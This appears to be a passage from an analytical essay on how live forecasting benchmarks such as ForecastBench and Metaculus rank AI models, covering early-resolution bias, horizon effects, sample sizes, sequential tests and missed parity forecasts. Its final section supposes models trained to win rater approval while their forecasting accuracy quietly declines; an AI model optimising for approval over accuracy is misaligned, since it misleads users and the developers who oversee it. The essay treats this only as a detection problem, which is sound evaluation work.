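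One remedy is to average the short-delay and long-delay questions separately, then combine the two averages in the proportions in which the benchmark asked them, 63% and 37%. At week 12 this gives model B its correct expected lead of 0.008. But only about 39 of the 720 questions resolved by then are long-delay, and they get 37% of the weight, so the result is about as precise as an unweighted average of 250 questions. Those 39 questions also have delays of 8 to 12 weeks, so they don't measure how the models do over six months.

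The other remedy is to wait until nearly all of a batch has resolved before scoring any of it. With these delays, it takes 24 weeks for 95% of a batch to resolve.

### How short the scored horizons are

On ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues set eight dates for each dataset question: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, then 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. The eight horizons average about two and a half years. For the two autumn 2025 rounds that Murphy used, only the first three horizons had resolved by 10 April 2026, and those average six weeks. When a model joins the main leaderboard, 50 days after its first forecasts, only the 7-day and 30-day outcomes are known. No three-year forecasts have resolved yet, because the benchmark began in 2024.

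Researchers sometimes compare systems even earlier. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) scores several forecasting agents on the 229 questions from ForecastBench's 30 August 2026 round that had resolved by 16 September. All of them resolved within 17 days, so the comparison excludes the round's 30-day outcomes. It may well be right about short-range forecasting, but it can't show which agent is better over a month or more.

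Questions that resolve early also tend to be easier. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), a study of prediction markets, found that prices within 30 days of settlement had a Brier score of 0.032, compared with 0.107 for prices more than 180 days away. Some of the difference arises because traders dislike locking up money for months, which distorts long-dated prices, but correcting for this improved the Brier scores only modestly. The difference of 0.075 is several times larger than most of the skill gaps discussed so far. A new model with only short-horizon results could therefore look far better than an equally good older model with a full set of results.

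Not every long-range question is hard. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 90,000 forecasts from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their predictions. On a given question, forecasts usually became more accurate as the resolution approached. Across questions, however, the correlation between how long a question took to resolve and its Brier score was close to zero (−0.01 on Metaculus and −0.05 on PredictionBook). People may ask easier questions about the distant future, for example about dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen. The analysis could include only questions that had already resolved, so it has the same selection problem as an early leaderboard.

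ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment can correct for long-range questions being harder for every forecaster, but not for a model's advantage changing in size and direction with the horizon, as in the example with models A and B.

### Events that happen early

Deadlines create a separate bias. For example, a comparison might use 100 questions on whether various events will happen within a year. Each event has a true probability of 20%, and those that happen are spread evenly over the year. Model A correctly gives 20% every time, and model B gives 40%.

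| Time since the forecasts | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Model A's Brier score | Model B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 6 months | 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 9 months | 15 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Model B appears far ahead until the last day of the year, when it falls behind. Every question that resolves before the deadline resolves yes, so whichever model gave the higher probabilities gets the better early scores.

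A real benchmark also has questions that resolve on schedule, which dilutes the bias, but a small share of early yeses can still reverse a ranking. If model A is exactly right and model B's forecasts are too high by *b*, model B takes the lead once early yeses exceed a share *b*/[2(1 − *q*)] of the resolved questions, where *q* is the true probability. That share is 12.5% in the example, but it would be about 3% if model B had forecast 0.25 instead of 0.4, so a ranking is easiest to reverse when the models are close in accuracy.

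Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low when Lehmann checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, and they matched the outcomes only at the very end.

Lehmann then examined all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024, with about 435,000 forecasts. Only 35 questions, or 1.7%, had scheduled resolution dates still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the share of events that happened, among forecasts of a given probability, by 1.47 percentage points. By the formula above, a 1.7% share of such questions would be enough to reverse the order of two models if, for events with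 a true probability of 20%, one model's forecasts were exactly right and the other's were too high by less than 2.8 points.

The same selection affects questions that ask for a date. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions on when various developments in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Five had resolved before the date by which forecasters had given the event only a 25% chance. Questions about developments that were running late were still unresolved, so these early results cannot show on their own that forecasters expected AI to progress too slowly. The paper therefore also checked how many of all 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by the time of the analysis.

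In pastcasting, early resolution can reveal the answer to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Here the early answer is no because the question asks whether something will last, but the problem is the same. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another.

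### Scoring by the planned closing date

The remedy for both live comparisons and pastcasting is to score a question only after its planned closing date, even if its outcome is known sooner. In the example with 100 questions, all 100 would be scored together after a year. Lehmann recommends this filter and notes that Metaculus already adjusts its public track record for the bias. For pastcasting, Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule of using a question only if the evaluator could have verified any of its possible answers by the time of the test.

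The rule also removes an incentive to exaggerate probabilities. If a question counts towards an early ranking only when it resolves yes, the best forecast for that ranking is 1, however unlikely the event is. A developer who wanted good publicity in the first month could raise every probability on questions with distant deadlines.

This leaves known outcomes unused, sometimes for years. Lehmann therefore prefers to ask forecasters how the probability is spread over time. If a model gives a probability for each month, evaluators can score each month as it ends, including months when nothing happens.

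Without such forecasts, an analyst can assume that the risk is constant. In 2008, for example, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. It gave the Ridgecrest area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over 30 years is a 3.8% chance over the first 11. The analyst can then score the forecasts for every area in 2019, including those that had no earthquake. The assumption works less well for political events, whose risk can change sharply around an election or a summit.

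ForecastBench's original practice of scoring open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast can also remove the bias. After three months in the example, a well-calibrated crowd would give the 95 remaining events a 15.8% chance, because 15 of them will still happen. Using 0.158 as the provisional outcome for those questions and 1 for the five that resolved gives model A a lead of 0.04, which is its true advantage. This works for the Brier score because the difference between two models' scores is linear in the outcome, but it depends on the crowd being right on average.

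Dataset questions resolve on fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. In Murphy's data, only 12% of the 200 resolved market questions had a yes answer, so early yeses made up at most 12% of them. The true share was probably much smaller, since many of those events may have happened close to the deadline.

### Question types that resolve quickly

On ForecastBench, dataset questions resolve faster than market questions. About five months after the two rounds that Murphy used, roughly 200 of the 250 dataset questions in each round had at least one outcome, compared with about 100 of the 250 market questions. If market delays were exponential, these counts would imply a mean delay of about 44 weeks. At ForecastBench's actual rate of 125 market questions a week, the formula then gives about 190 resolved questions by week 12, instead of the 720 in the first table.

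With about three outcomes per dataset question, a full round would have around 600 dataset outcomes and 100 market outcomes. Suppose model A is better by 0.01 on dataset questions and model B is better by 0.02 on market questions. Averaging all 700 outcomes puts model A ahead by 0.006. Giving the two types equal weight, as the main leaderboard does, puts model B ahead by 0.005.

Even with equal weights, the resolved market questions aren't representative of all market questions. Murphy's resolved market questions had horizons of one week to five months. A question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 belongs to the same half of the benchmark, but it can't affect anyone's score for years.

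The preliminary leaderboard, which lists models after about ten days, has no market questions. In March 2026, it showed four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters' median forecast, and some commentators took this as proof that AI had caught up. By 13 April, according to Good Judgment, three of the four had fallen below the median as more questions resolved.

Good Judgment called the early result noise in a small sample, which is plausible. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the superforecasters and is ahead on its first outcomes. The chance that it is behind is 25% once it has twice as many outcomes, and 33% once it has four times as many. It would still be unusual for three out of four models to fall behind if they were independent, but models from the same developer probably make similar forecasts, so their scores are likely to rise and fall together.

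A change in the mix of horizons could also explain the reversal. The first outcomes on the preliminary leaderboard are for 7-day forecasts, and the 30-day outcomes arrive three weeks later. If the DeepMind models were stronger over a week than over a month, they would have dropped in the standings as the 30-day outcomes arrived, and the early result would have been correct about 7-day forecasts. The published standings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but separate scores for each horizon would help.

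Good Judgment is right to warn about the preliminary leaderboard, but the reversal is weaker evidence about how AI and superforecasters compare, because the Forecasting Research Institute's July finding of likely parity came from the main leaderboard.

### Rankings that change with the horizon

A difference between two systems may appear only at longer horizons, so a benchmark that stops early can miss it. FutureSearch compared Claude Opus 4.8 running in FutureSearch's own research software with the same model running in its developer's. The two versions tied on questions forecast 30 days ahead (p = 0.95), but at 60 days the version in the developer's software did worse, with a Brier score of 0.154 against about 0.145 for the other (p = 0.03).

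However, a significant result at 60 days and none at 30 is not strong evidence that the horizon matters, because the right test is whether the two gaps differ from each other. A gap of 0.009 with a p-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.004. If the 30-day comparison was about as precise and its gap was close to zero, the change between 30 and 60 days is 0.009 with a standard error of 0.006, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. FutureSearch adds that GPT-5.5 seemed to have the same weakness in its own developer's software, which makes the pattern more credible, but the comparison used pastcasting rather than live forecasts.

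Such effects take a lot of data to confirm. If half the questions are short-range and half are long-range, the difference between the models' short-range and long-range gaps has twice the standard error of their overall gap. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gap therefore takes four times as many questions as detecting the overall gap. A benchmark that can barely separate two models can almost never show that their ranking depends on the horizon.

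Rankings can change even within the last few days before an outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares language models' estimates of forthcoming economic statistics with the Bloomberg consensus of economists' forecasts. A score of zero means a model did as well as the consensus, and a negative score means it did worse. When only forecasts from the day before each release were counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical baseline.

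The top two models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, also swapped places, but they were only 0.010 apart and Qwen's 90% interval ran from −0.033 to 0.009, so the swap could easily be luck. Claude's fall is harder to explain by luck, but the shorter horizon may not be the only cause, because the new scoring also replaced separate forecasts with a daily median.

### Does skill at short horizons carry over to long ones?

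Early results would still be useful if the models that forecast best over a few weeks also forecast best over a few years. This requires the early ranking to reflect skill rather than luck. That skill must also come from abilities that matter at any horizon, such as finding relevant evidence and knowing how often similar events happen. Finally, the leading models must not have a weakness that appears only at long horizons and is large enough to cancel their advantage.

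If half the variation in forecasters' early scores is luck, the correlation between those scores and their later skill can't exceed about 0.71, even if skill carries over perfectly. This limit matters for the largest recent study of human forecasters, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve.

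The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This finding concerns what accurate forecasters believe about the distant future. Whether those beliefs are right is unknown, so the finding doesn't show that short-range skill fails to carry over, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The most and least accurate groups were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart on the early questions, which left little difference in measured skill to correlate with anything. Given this result, early accuracy can't yet settle the disagreement about long-term risks. The next wave of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a direct comparison of accuracy over short and medium horizons.

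Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied much longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked where borders would change. The last questions resolved in 2022.

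On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others had 0.057. On borders, the scores were 0.097 and 0.092, which did not differ significantly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, found that the nuclear specialists' advantage grew with the horizon. At 25 years, there was a 97% chance that they had given a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, compared with 89% for the others. For border changes, the figure was 86% even at five years, so the topic mattered more than the horizon in this study.

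These results support the idea that real expertise lasts, but the study was small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The horizons also overlapped. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which counted as a yes for the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. Anyone who had given Pakistan a high probability gained at all three horizons from a single event, so some of the apparent carry-over between horizons came from this overlap. The significance tests still treated each combination of country and horizon as a separate observation.

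Tetlock and colleagues describe how two camps would interpret the findings. Sceptics about long-range forecasting think small, unforeseeable events change the course of history, so any long-range success probably reflects luck or easy questions. They can point out that the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving topics and that the specialists had no advantage on questions about borders. More optimistic researchers expect some areas to be predictable for decades, and they can reply that the nuclear specialists succeeded while spending about a minute on each country. The optimists have the better case that long-range skill can exist, but the sceptics are right that success on one favourable topic is a weak basis for expecting it elsewhere.

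The same study found that most participants raised their probabilities too little as the horizon grew. For example, if an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A forecaster who adjusts too little can forecast very well at five years and poorly at 25, and no amount of five-year data would reveal the problem.

### When more capable models do worse

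*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found a weakness in language models at long horizons. The study used a strategy game in which AI players build rival civilisations. Language models read a report on the state of a game and forecast quantities such as each civilisation's population or treasury at seven future points. They gave five quantiles for each quantity, from low to high.

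Across 28 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, so more capable models tended to be less accurate on the longest-range questions. If these two correlations are right, the correlation between models' short-range and long-range accuracy can't be higher than 0.39, and it may well be negative.

The cause was accelerating growth followed by a crash. The more capable models detected the trend and extrapolated it, which pushed the top of their forecast range far above the actual outcome. When Merrill and colleagues gave models artificial data with steady growth and a similar crash, the more capable models did better, so a crash alone doesn't produce the effect. Real data on US measles from 1928 to 1962 showed the same reversal, from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks, but data on influenza, which grows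 less explosively, did not.

Telling the models what the data represented sometimes helped. On COVID-19 data, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. On hyperinflation data, this context made no difference, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 considered that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation in the 1980s but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

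These findings are a serious problem for carry-over in general, but less so for the live benchmarks described here. On yes-or-no questions in the same strategy game, scored by Brier score, more capable models were still better at the longest horizon (correlation +0.45). When the question is whether a treasury will exceed its current level, a model can lose at most 1 point, however absurd its estimate of the amount. A score for the whole range has no such limit. ForecastBench's planned quantile questions are therefore more likely to show a reversal than its existing questions, especially on fast-growing quantities.

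For yes-or-no questions, then, an early lead is a reasonable provisional guide to the next few months if it is too large to be luck and the later questions are of similar types. It is much less reliable over several years, and there are no live results for language models over that long a period. ForecastBench's first three-year outcomes are due in July 2027, about when the funding Karger and colleagues announced in 2025 was due to run out. ForecastBench will use those outcomes to score forecasts from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have long since replaced.

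## Whether evidence can keep pace with model releases

Live comparisons take time, and developers now release new models weeks apart. A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. A new model usually forecasts only slightly better than the one before it.
2. Confirming such a small improvement takes thousands of resolved questions.
3. Those questions take months to resolve.
4. By then, the developer has replaced both models.

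If all of this is true, live comparisons can only rank models that are already out of date. The argument holds for two consecutive releases that follow the average trend, but not when one release is much better or worse than the last, or when the comparison covers a year of releases.

### How fast forecasting scores improve

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best Brier score on ForecastBench was improving by 0.016 a year overall and by 0.036 a year on market questions without prices in the prompt. The table uses the sample-size formula, with a σ of 0.10, to show what these rates imply for two models.

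| Time between releases | Gap at 0.016 a year | Questions needed | Gap at 0.036 a year | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.0009 | about 73,000 | 0.002 | about 14,000 |
| 3 months | 0.004 | about 3,900 | 0.009 | about 760 |
| 6 months | 0.008 | about 970 | 0.018 | about 190 |
| 12 months | 0.016 | about 240 | 0.036 | about 50 |

The pessimist is right about models released three months apart or less, at least at the slower rate. For models released a year apart, a few hundred questions are enough. The noise is probably higher without prices, because the forecasts differ more. If σ were 0.15, every required number of questions would be 2.25 times as large.

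Progress looks slow on the main leaderboard partly because models there are shown the market price, which accounts for much of their accuracy. ForecastBench runs its own models on identical market questions with and without the price. Dominus found median Brier Index values of 68.1 with it and 51.5 without, or Brier scores of roughly 0.10 and 0.24. Showing a model the price therefore improves its score as much as about eight years of progress at 0.016 a year. Generations of models are easiest to tell apart on the Baseline leaderboard, which withholds prices, but the Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

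Newer figures give a similar rate up to late 2025. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report that the Brier score improved from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 that ran a year later.

Progress may have been faster in 2026. In April, the best AI score on market questions was about 0.002 worse than the market's. By August, Cassi's entry of 10 May was 0.022 better than the market. An improvement of 0.024 in four months would be about 0.07 a year, more than four times the earlier rate for market questions. This estimate is rough, because Cassi's score alone has a standard error of about 0.009 and the top entry in a large field has usually benefited from some luck. Even so, the jump was visible quickly. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions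 on 29 June, which was 50 days after 10 May and the first day the new entry could have appeared on the main leaderboard.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, estimates that AI scores on Metaculus are improving by 0.9 points a month. In Metaculus's spring 2026 season, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, so each bot's score had a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the random errors in two bots' scores were independent, a season of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 7.6 points or more, which is about eight and a half months of progress at 0.9 points a month.

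### Models that depart from the trend

Releases vary widely around the average rate. The table shows four OpenAI models on the Metaculus model leaderboard as of June 2026. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Released | Score | Score at high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | not in the top 20 | 13.4 |

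At 0.9 points a month, scores should have risen by about 7 points in eight months. Apart from GPT-5.1 at high effort, the models' scores barely changed. No realistic number of questions would be enough to rank o3 and GPT-5 reliably if their true scores are 0.1 points apart.

The pattern was very different for Anthropic's models on the same leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 12.3 at high effort. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, in November, scored 19.5, a gain that would take eight months at the average rate of progress. However, Opus 4.5 also had a larger allowance for reasoning.

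Google's Gemini 3 Pro was another large improvement. On the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated automatically, its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. The two models came out about three months apart, but the gap of 0.015 equals nearly a year of progress on ForecastBench. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among five models in all 10,000 bootstrap samples. With a σ between 0.10 and 0.13, about 300 to 500 questions would have been enough to distinguish it from GPT-5.

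Metaculus's contest between bots and professionals had both a long period without visible progress and a sudden jump. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 against the professionals. New models came out throughout this period, but the scores, if anything, got worse. Metaculus noted that the bots' true score might have been about −15 in all four seasons. The contest added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, so the seasons are not fully comparable.

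The bots then improved by 18.8 points, to −1.25, in spring 2026. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 points for that change, so it was four standard errors, even though each season had fewer than 100 shared questions. The next change was too small to detect: Wilson reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is also how much the bots should gain in four months at 0.9 points a month. A one-sided test therefore had only about a 26% chance of detecting a typical season's progress.

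### Producing more questions

AI can write forecasting questions when they are scarce. Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles and forecasts of company revenue. AI agents turned these into 14,073 questions, and other agents discarded those that were vague, poor in quality or hard to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 remained.

This solves the problem of labour, since an expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question by hand and would have needed about 325 hours for the whole set. It does less to reduce delay, because the whole process still took about three and a half months. The agents wrote questions around the end of September 2025 about outcomes between 15 October and 31 December, and resolved them in mid-January.

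The questions also favour subjects that agents can check. Bosse and colleagues kept only those that a checking agent considered very certain to be resolvable, and they found that agents struggle with searchable databases and with obscure events that did not happen. News-based questions also cluster by topic. The set had 121 questions about diplomacy over the Gaza war and 61 about Iran's nuclear programme. Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of score differences would make a batch of 3,900 questions worth only about 800 independent ones.

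Incorrectly recorded outcomes can distort a comparison more than correlation does. An expert rechecked 100 of the automatic resolutions and found that two were wrong. Suppose every event has a true probability of 10%, model A forecasts 10% and model B forecasts 15%. Model A's expected lead is 0.0025. If 2% of the outcomes are recorded incorrectly, most of these errors turn a no into a yes, and the expected lead shrinks to 0.0009. If the error rate is above about 3%, model B comes out ahead. Adding more questions can't fix this, because it only reduces noise, while these errors change the expected scores.

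Sport provides a steadier supply of questions with clear outcomes. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, with some forecasts made only two hours before kick-off. Access to web search improved the Brier score by 0.023. The major leagues can supply dozens of matches a week, and the project was preparing to cover them from autumn 2026.

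At 40 football matches a week, collecting 240 outcomes takes six weeks, and collecting 3,900 takes nearly two years. Football can therefore reveal a large difference between models soon after a release, but it is too slow to detect an average quarter's progress. Noise levels from yes-or-no questions apply only roughly here, because a match has three possible outcomes. Football is also a narrow subject, and a model that judges injuries and line-ups well may not judge court cases well. A model with web search can also look up the bookmakers' odds, which brings back the problem of copied prices.

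### What 10 days and 50 days can show

If σ is 0.10 and outcomes are independent, the 225 dataset questions behind ForecastBench's 10-day preliminary leaderboard are enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.017. Scores on dataset questions were improving by 0.020 a year, so that gap is about ten months of progress.

In practice, a model waits more than 50 days after its release to join the main leaderboard, because rounds are two weeks apart and it may miss the first one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The model entered its first round on 31 August and joined the leaderboard on 20 October, 74 days after its release.

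After analyzing how stable early rankings are, the institute chose 50 days. According to Dominus, the correlation for market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9. This fits the finding that about 70% of the top quarter stay in it, because a correlation of 0.8 implies 68% if scores follow a bell curve.

But the analysis covers the whole field, from very weak models to very strong ones. With a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9, two models picked at random would keep their order about 80% to 86% of the time. Consecutive releases are much closer together than a random pair, so their order is much more likely to change. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in July 2026 that the same analysis suggests the preliminary results are robust. They may be robust overall, but three of the four Google DeepMind models that led the superforecasters in March had fallen behind by mid-April.

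The next table estimates what the main leaderboard can show as time passes. It assumes that two models enter every round, σ is 0.10 for both question types, and all outcomes are independent. It weights the two types equally and uses the 44-week mean delay for market questions from the previous section.

| Time since first forecasts | Market outcomes | Dataset outcomes | Smallest detectable gap | Equivalent progress at 0.016 a year |
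|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | about 90 | about 1,500 | 0.014 | 10 months |
| 20 weeks | about 490 | about 5,500 | 0.006 | 4.4 months |
| 26 weeks | about 800 | about 8,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 months |
| 52 weeks | about 2,700 | about 21,000 | 0.003 | 2 months |

After 20 weeks (about four and a half months) of live forecasts, the leaderboard can separate two models that are about four and a half months of progress apart. With a σ of 0.15, the wait and the detectable progress would become equal at about five and a half months, and with correlated outcomes it would be later still. The slow market questions cause most of the wait. At 20 weeks, an unlimited supply of dataset outcomes would reduce the smallest detectable gap by only about 4%.

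### Releases three weeks apart

Some releases in 2026 came much closer together than this. In August, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). At that pace, a model would have two successors before it joined ForecastBench's main leaderboard, even if it entered a round on the day of its release.

Evidence cannot keep pace with models released three weeks apart. Detecting three weeks of average progress takes about 73,000 questions, far more than any live benchmark has.

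However, some older comparisons remain useful after a new release. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so a new one does not necessarily replace the company's strongest model. Companies also keep using a model after its successor appears. Someone who has used the same model for a year and is thinking of switching needs to compare models about a year apart, which takes roughly 240 questions at the average rate. The benchmark has to keep running the old model so that both models answer the same questions.

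An old model is not a fixed standard, though, because its knowledge becomes outdated. Metaculus therefore ranks models using only the forecasts they made within a year of their first one. The main tournament has three seasons a year with 300 to 500 questions each, so it can supply only about 900 to 1,500 questions per model, and waiting longer does not raise that limit.

### Checking a leaderboard every night

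ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night. Dominus counted 121 published versions of one leaderboard file between early March and 11 August 2026. A developer who checks each version and announces a win as soon as the lead looks significant has a much greater than 5% chance of a false alarm.

The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm for a two-sided 5% test, with the same number of independent new outcomes before each check.

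| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. The simplest solution is to choose the test date in advance and ignore the leaderboard until then, but this wastes time if one model is far better.

One type of test that remains valid whenever the observer stops works like a betting account. An observer who suspects that model A is better starts with a balance of 1. After each question, the observer multiplies the balance by

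1 + 0.44 × (model B's Brier score − model A's Brier score).

If model A forecast 0.8 and model B forecast 0.6, a yes multiplies the balance by 1.053 and a no multiplies it by 0.877. If model A is not better, these bets lose money or break even on average. The chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The observer can therefore check every night and stop when the balance reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

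A stake of 0.44 makes the balance grow fastest when the skill gap is 0.01 and σ is 0.15. In that case, an ordinary test with a fixed number of questions needs about 1,400. The betting test has a 50% chance of finishing within about 1,000 questions and an 80% chance within about 1,900. A bad guess about the gap makes the betting test slower.

*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022) develops a test of this kind for yes-or-no forecasts. Its null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) tests the average difference instead, which suits leaderboards better because each model will be ahead on some kinds of question. It also provides confidence intervals that hold at all times at once, so a reader can check the interval on any night without correcting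 for earlier checks.

The guarantee requires that past outcomes don't predict which model the next one will favour. A live benchmark can break this condition by asking eight questions about the same share price, because a model that loses on the first will probably lose on the second. Treating related questions as a single bet reduces the problem. These tests also don't correct for which questions resolve first, so if early outcomes favour the worse model, the balance can reach 20 for that model.

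### Fitting one trend to many releases

Showing that AI forecasting is improving is much easier than showing which of two consecutive models is better. Suppose developers release one model a month for a year, scores improve by 0.016 a year, and every model's score has the same standard error, *s*. A straight line fitted to the 12 scores estimates the yearly improvement with a standard error of about *s*, so the improvement is 0.016/*s* times its standard error. Two consecutive models differ by 0.0013, and the standard error of their difference is 1.41*s*, so the difference is only 0.0009/*s* times its standard error. The first ratio is 17 times the second, so detecting the trend takes about 290 times fewer questions per model.

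Most of this advantage comes from the length of time covered. Comparing only the first and last models gives a signal 11 times as strong as comparing two consecutive ones. Including the ten models in between strengthens it by about another 50%. Frequent releases make consecutive models harder to tell apart, but they also give the trend more data points.

More questions can't remove all the uncertainty, because models' true scores do not fall exactly on a trend line. If they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.006, the yearly rate estimated from 12 models has a standard error of about 0.006, even if each model answers a million questions. Only more models or a longer period would reduce that error. The scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models above suggest that the scatter is large.

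A trend is also weak evidence about a particular model. Someone relying on the Metaculus trend in December 2025 would have expected GPT-5.2 to be about 7 points better than o3, but it was not.

### How the parity dates fared

The Forecasting Research Institute used trends like these to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. The last row of the table shows what happened.

| Date of estimate | Overall | Dataset questions | Market questions |
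|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026 | March or May 2027 | not given | not given |
| Parity reported | July 2026 | May 2026 | late June 2026 |

The estimates for dataset questions were a month late. For market questions, the first estimate was about three months early and the second about two months late. The first two overall estimates were four months late, and the March revision, which had the most data, was eight to ten months late.

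The overall dates were later than those for both halves of the benchmark. This can happen when different models lead each half, since the top score on each half can reach the superforecasters' level before any single model does so overall. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best language model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

Kučinskas and colleagues derived both dates in the March row from the same results, getting March 2027 from a straight line fitted to Brier scores and May 2027 from one fitted to the Brier Index. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, and they had no strong evidence about on which scale progress is closer to linear. They also warned that they had fitted the trend to few models over about two years, and that their intervals did not allow for a change in the rate of progress.

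The 95% intervals for all the overall estimates included July 2026. This only weakly supports the method, because each interval spanned nearly two years or more. The October estimate's interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

The estimates and the result are also not quite comparable. The October trend came from models with basic prompts and no access to news. The systems that reached parity in July included entries by outside teams, which could use search tools and combine several models. Part of the apparent acceleration may have come from opening the benchmark to these teams. Good Judgment adds that the July announcement included no analysis of whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices.

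In July, parity meant that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a standard that is easier to meet with less evidence. If the institute had collected half as many human forecasts in 2024, AI would probably have reached parity earlier without forecasting any better.

The Metaculus trend led to a similar forecast. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the best specialised systems at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. At 0.9 points a month, the gap would close in about six months. The estimate of 31 included an allowance of nine months' extra progress for the research software around the models, and that allowance was based on a figure about nine months old. In November, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought that specialised systems already equalled or beat top humans, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six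 months behind those systems.

### When approval rises and accuracy falls

These delays matter if a developer trains models to please the people who rate their answers. Ratings of a new model can arrive within days, but evidence about its forecasting accuracy takes months, so the developer could see approval rise before learning that accuracy had fallen.

Suppose each new release gets higher ratings but forecasts slightly worse, so that the Brier score worsens by 0.016 a year. Under the assumptions of the ForecastBench table above, reliably detecting this takes about nine months. The decline has to continue for about four and a half months to produce a gap of 0.006, and detecting that gap then takes 20 weeks of outcomes for the latest model's forecasts. Using only 50 days of outcomes would take longer, because the decline would have to continue for ten months before the gap was large enough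 to detect. A developer that releases a model every month would release about nine models in the nine months.

A sudden failure is much easier to catch. If one release worsens the Brier score by 0.03, about 70 independent dataset questions are enough to detect it. The 225 questions on the preliminary leaderboard would probably reveal it within about ten days.

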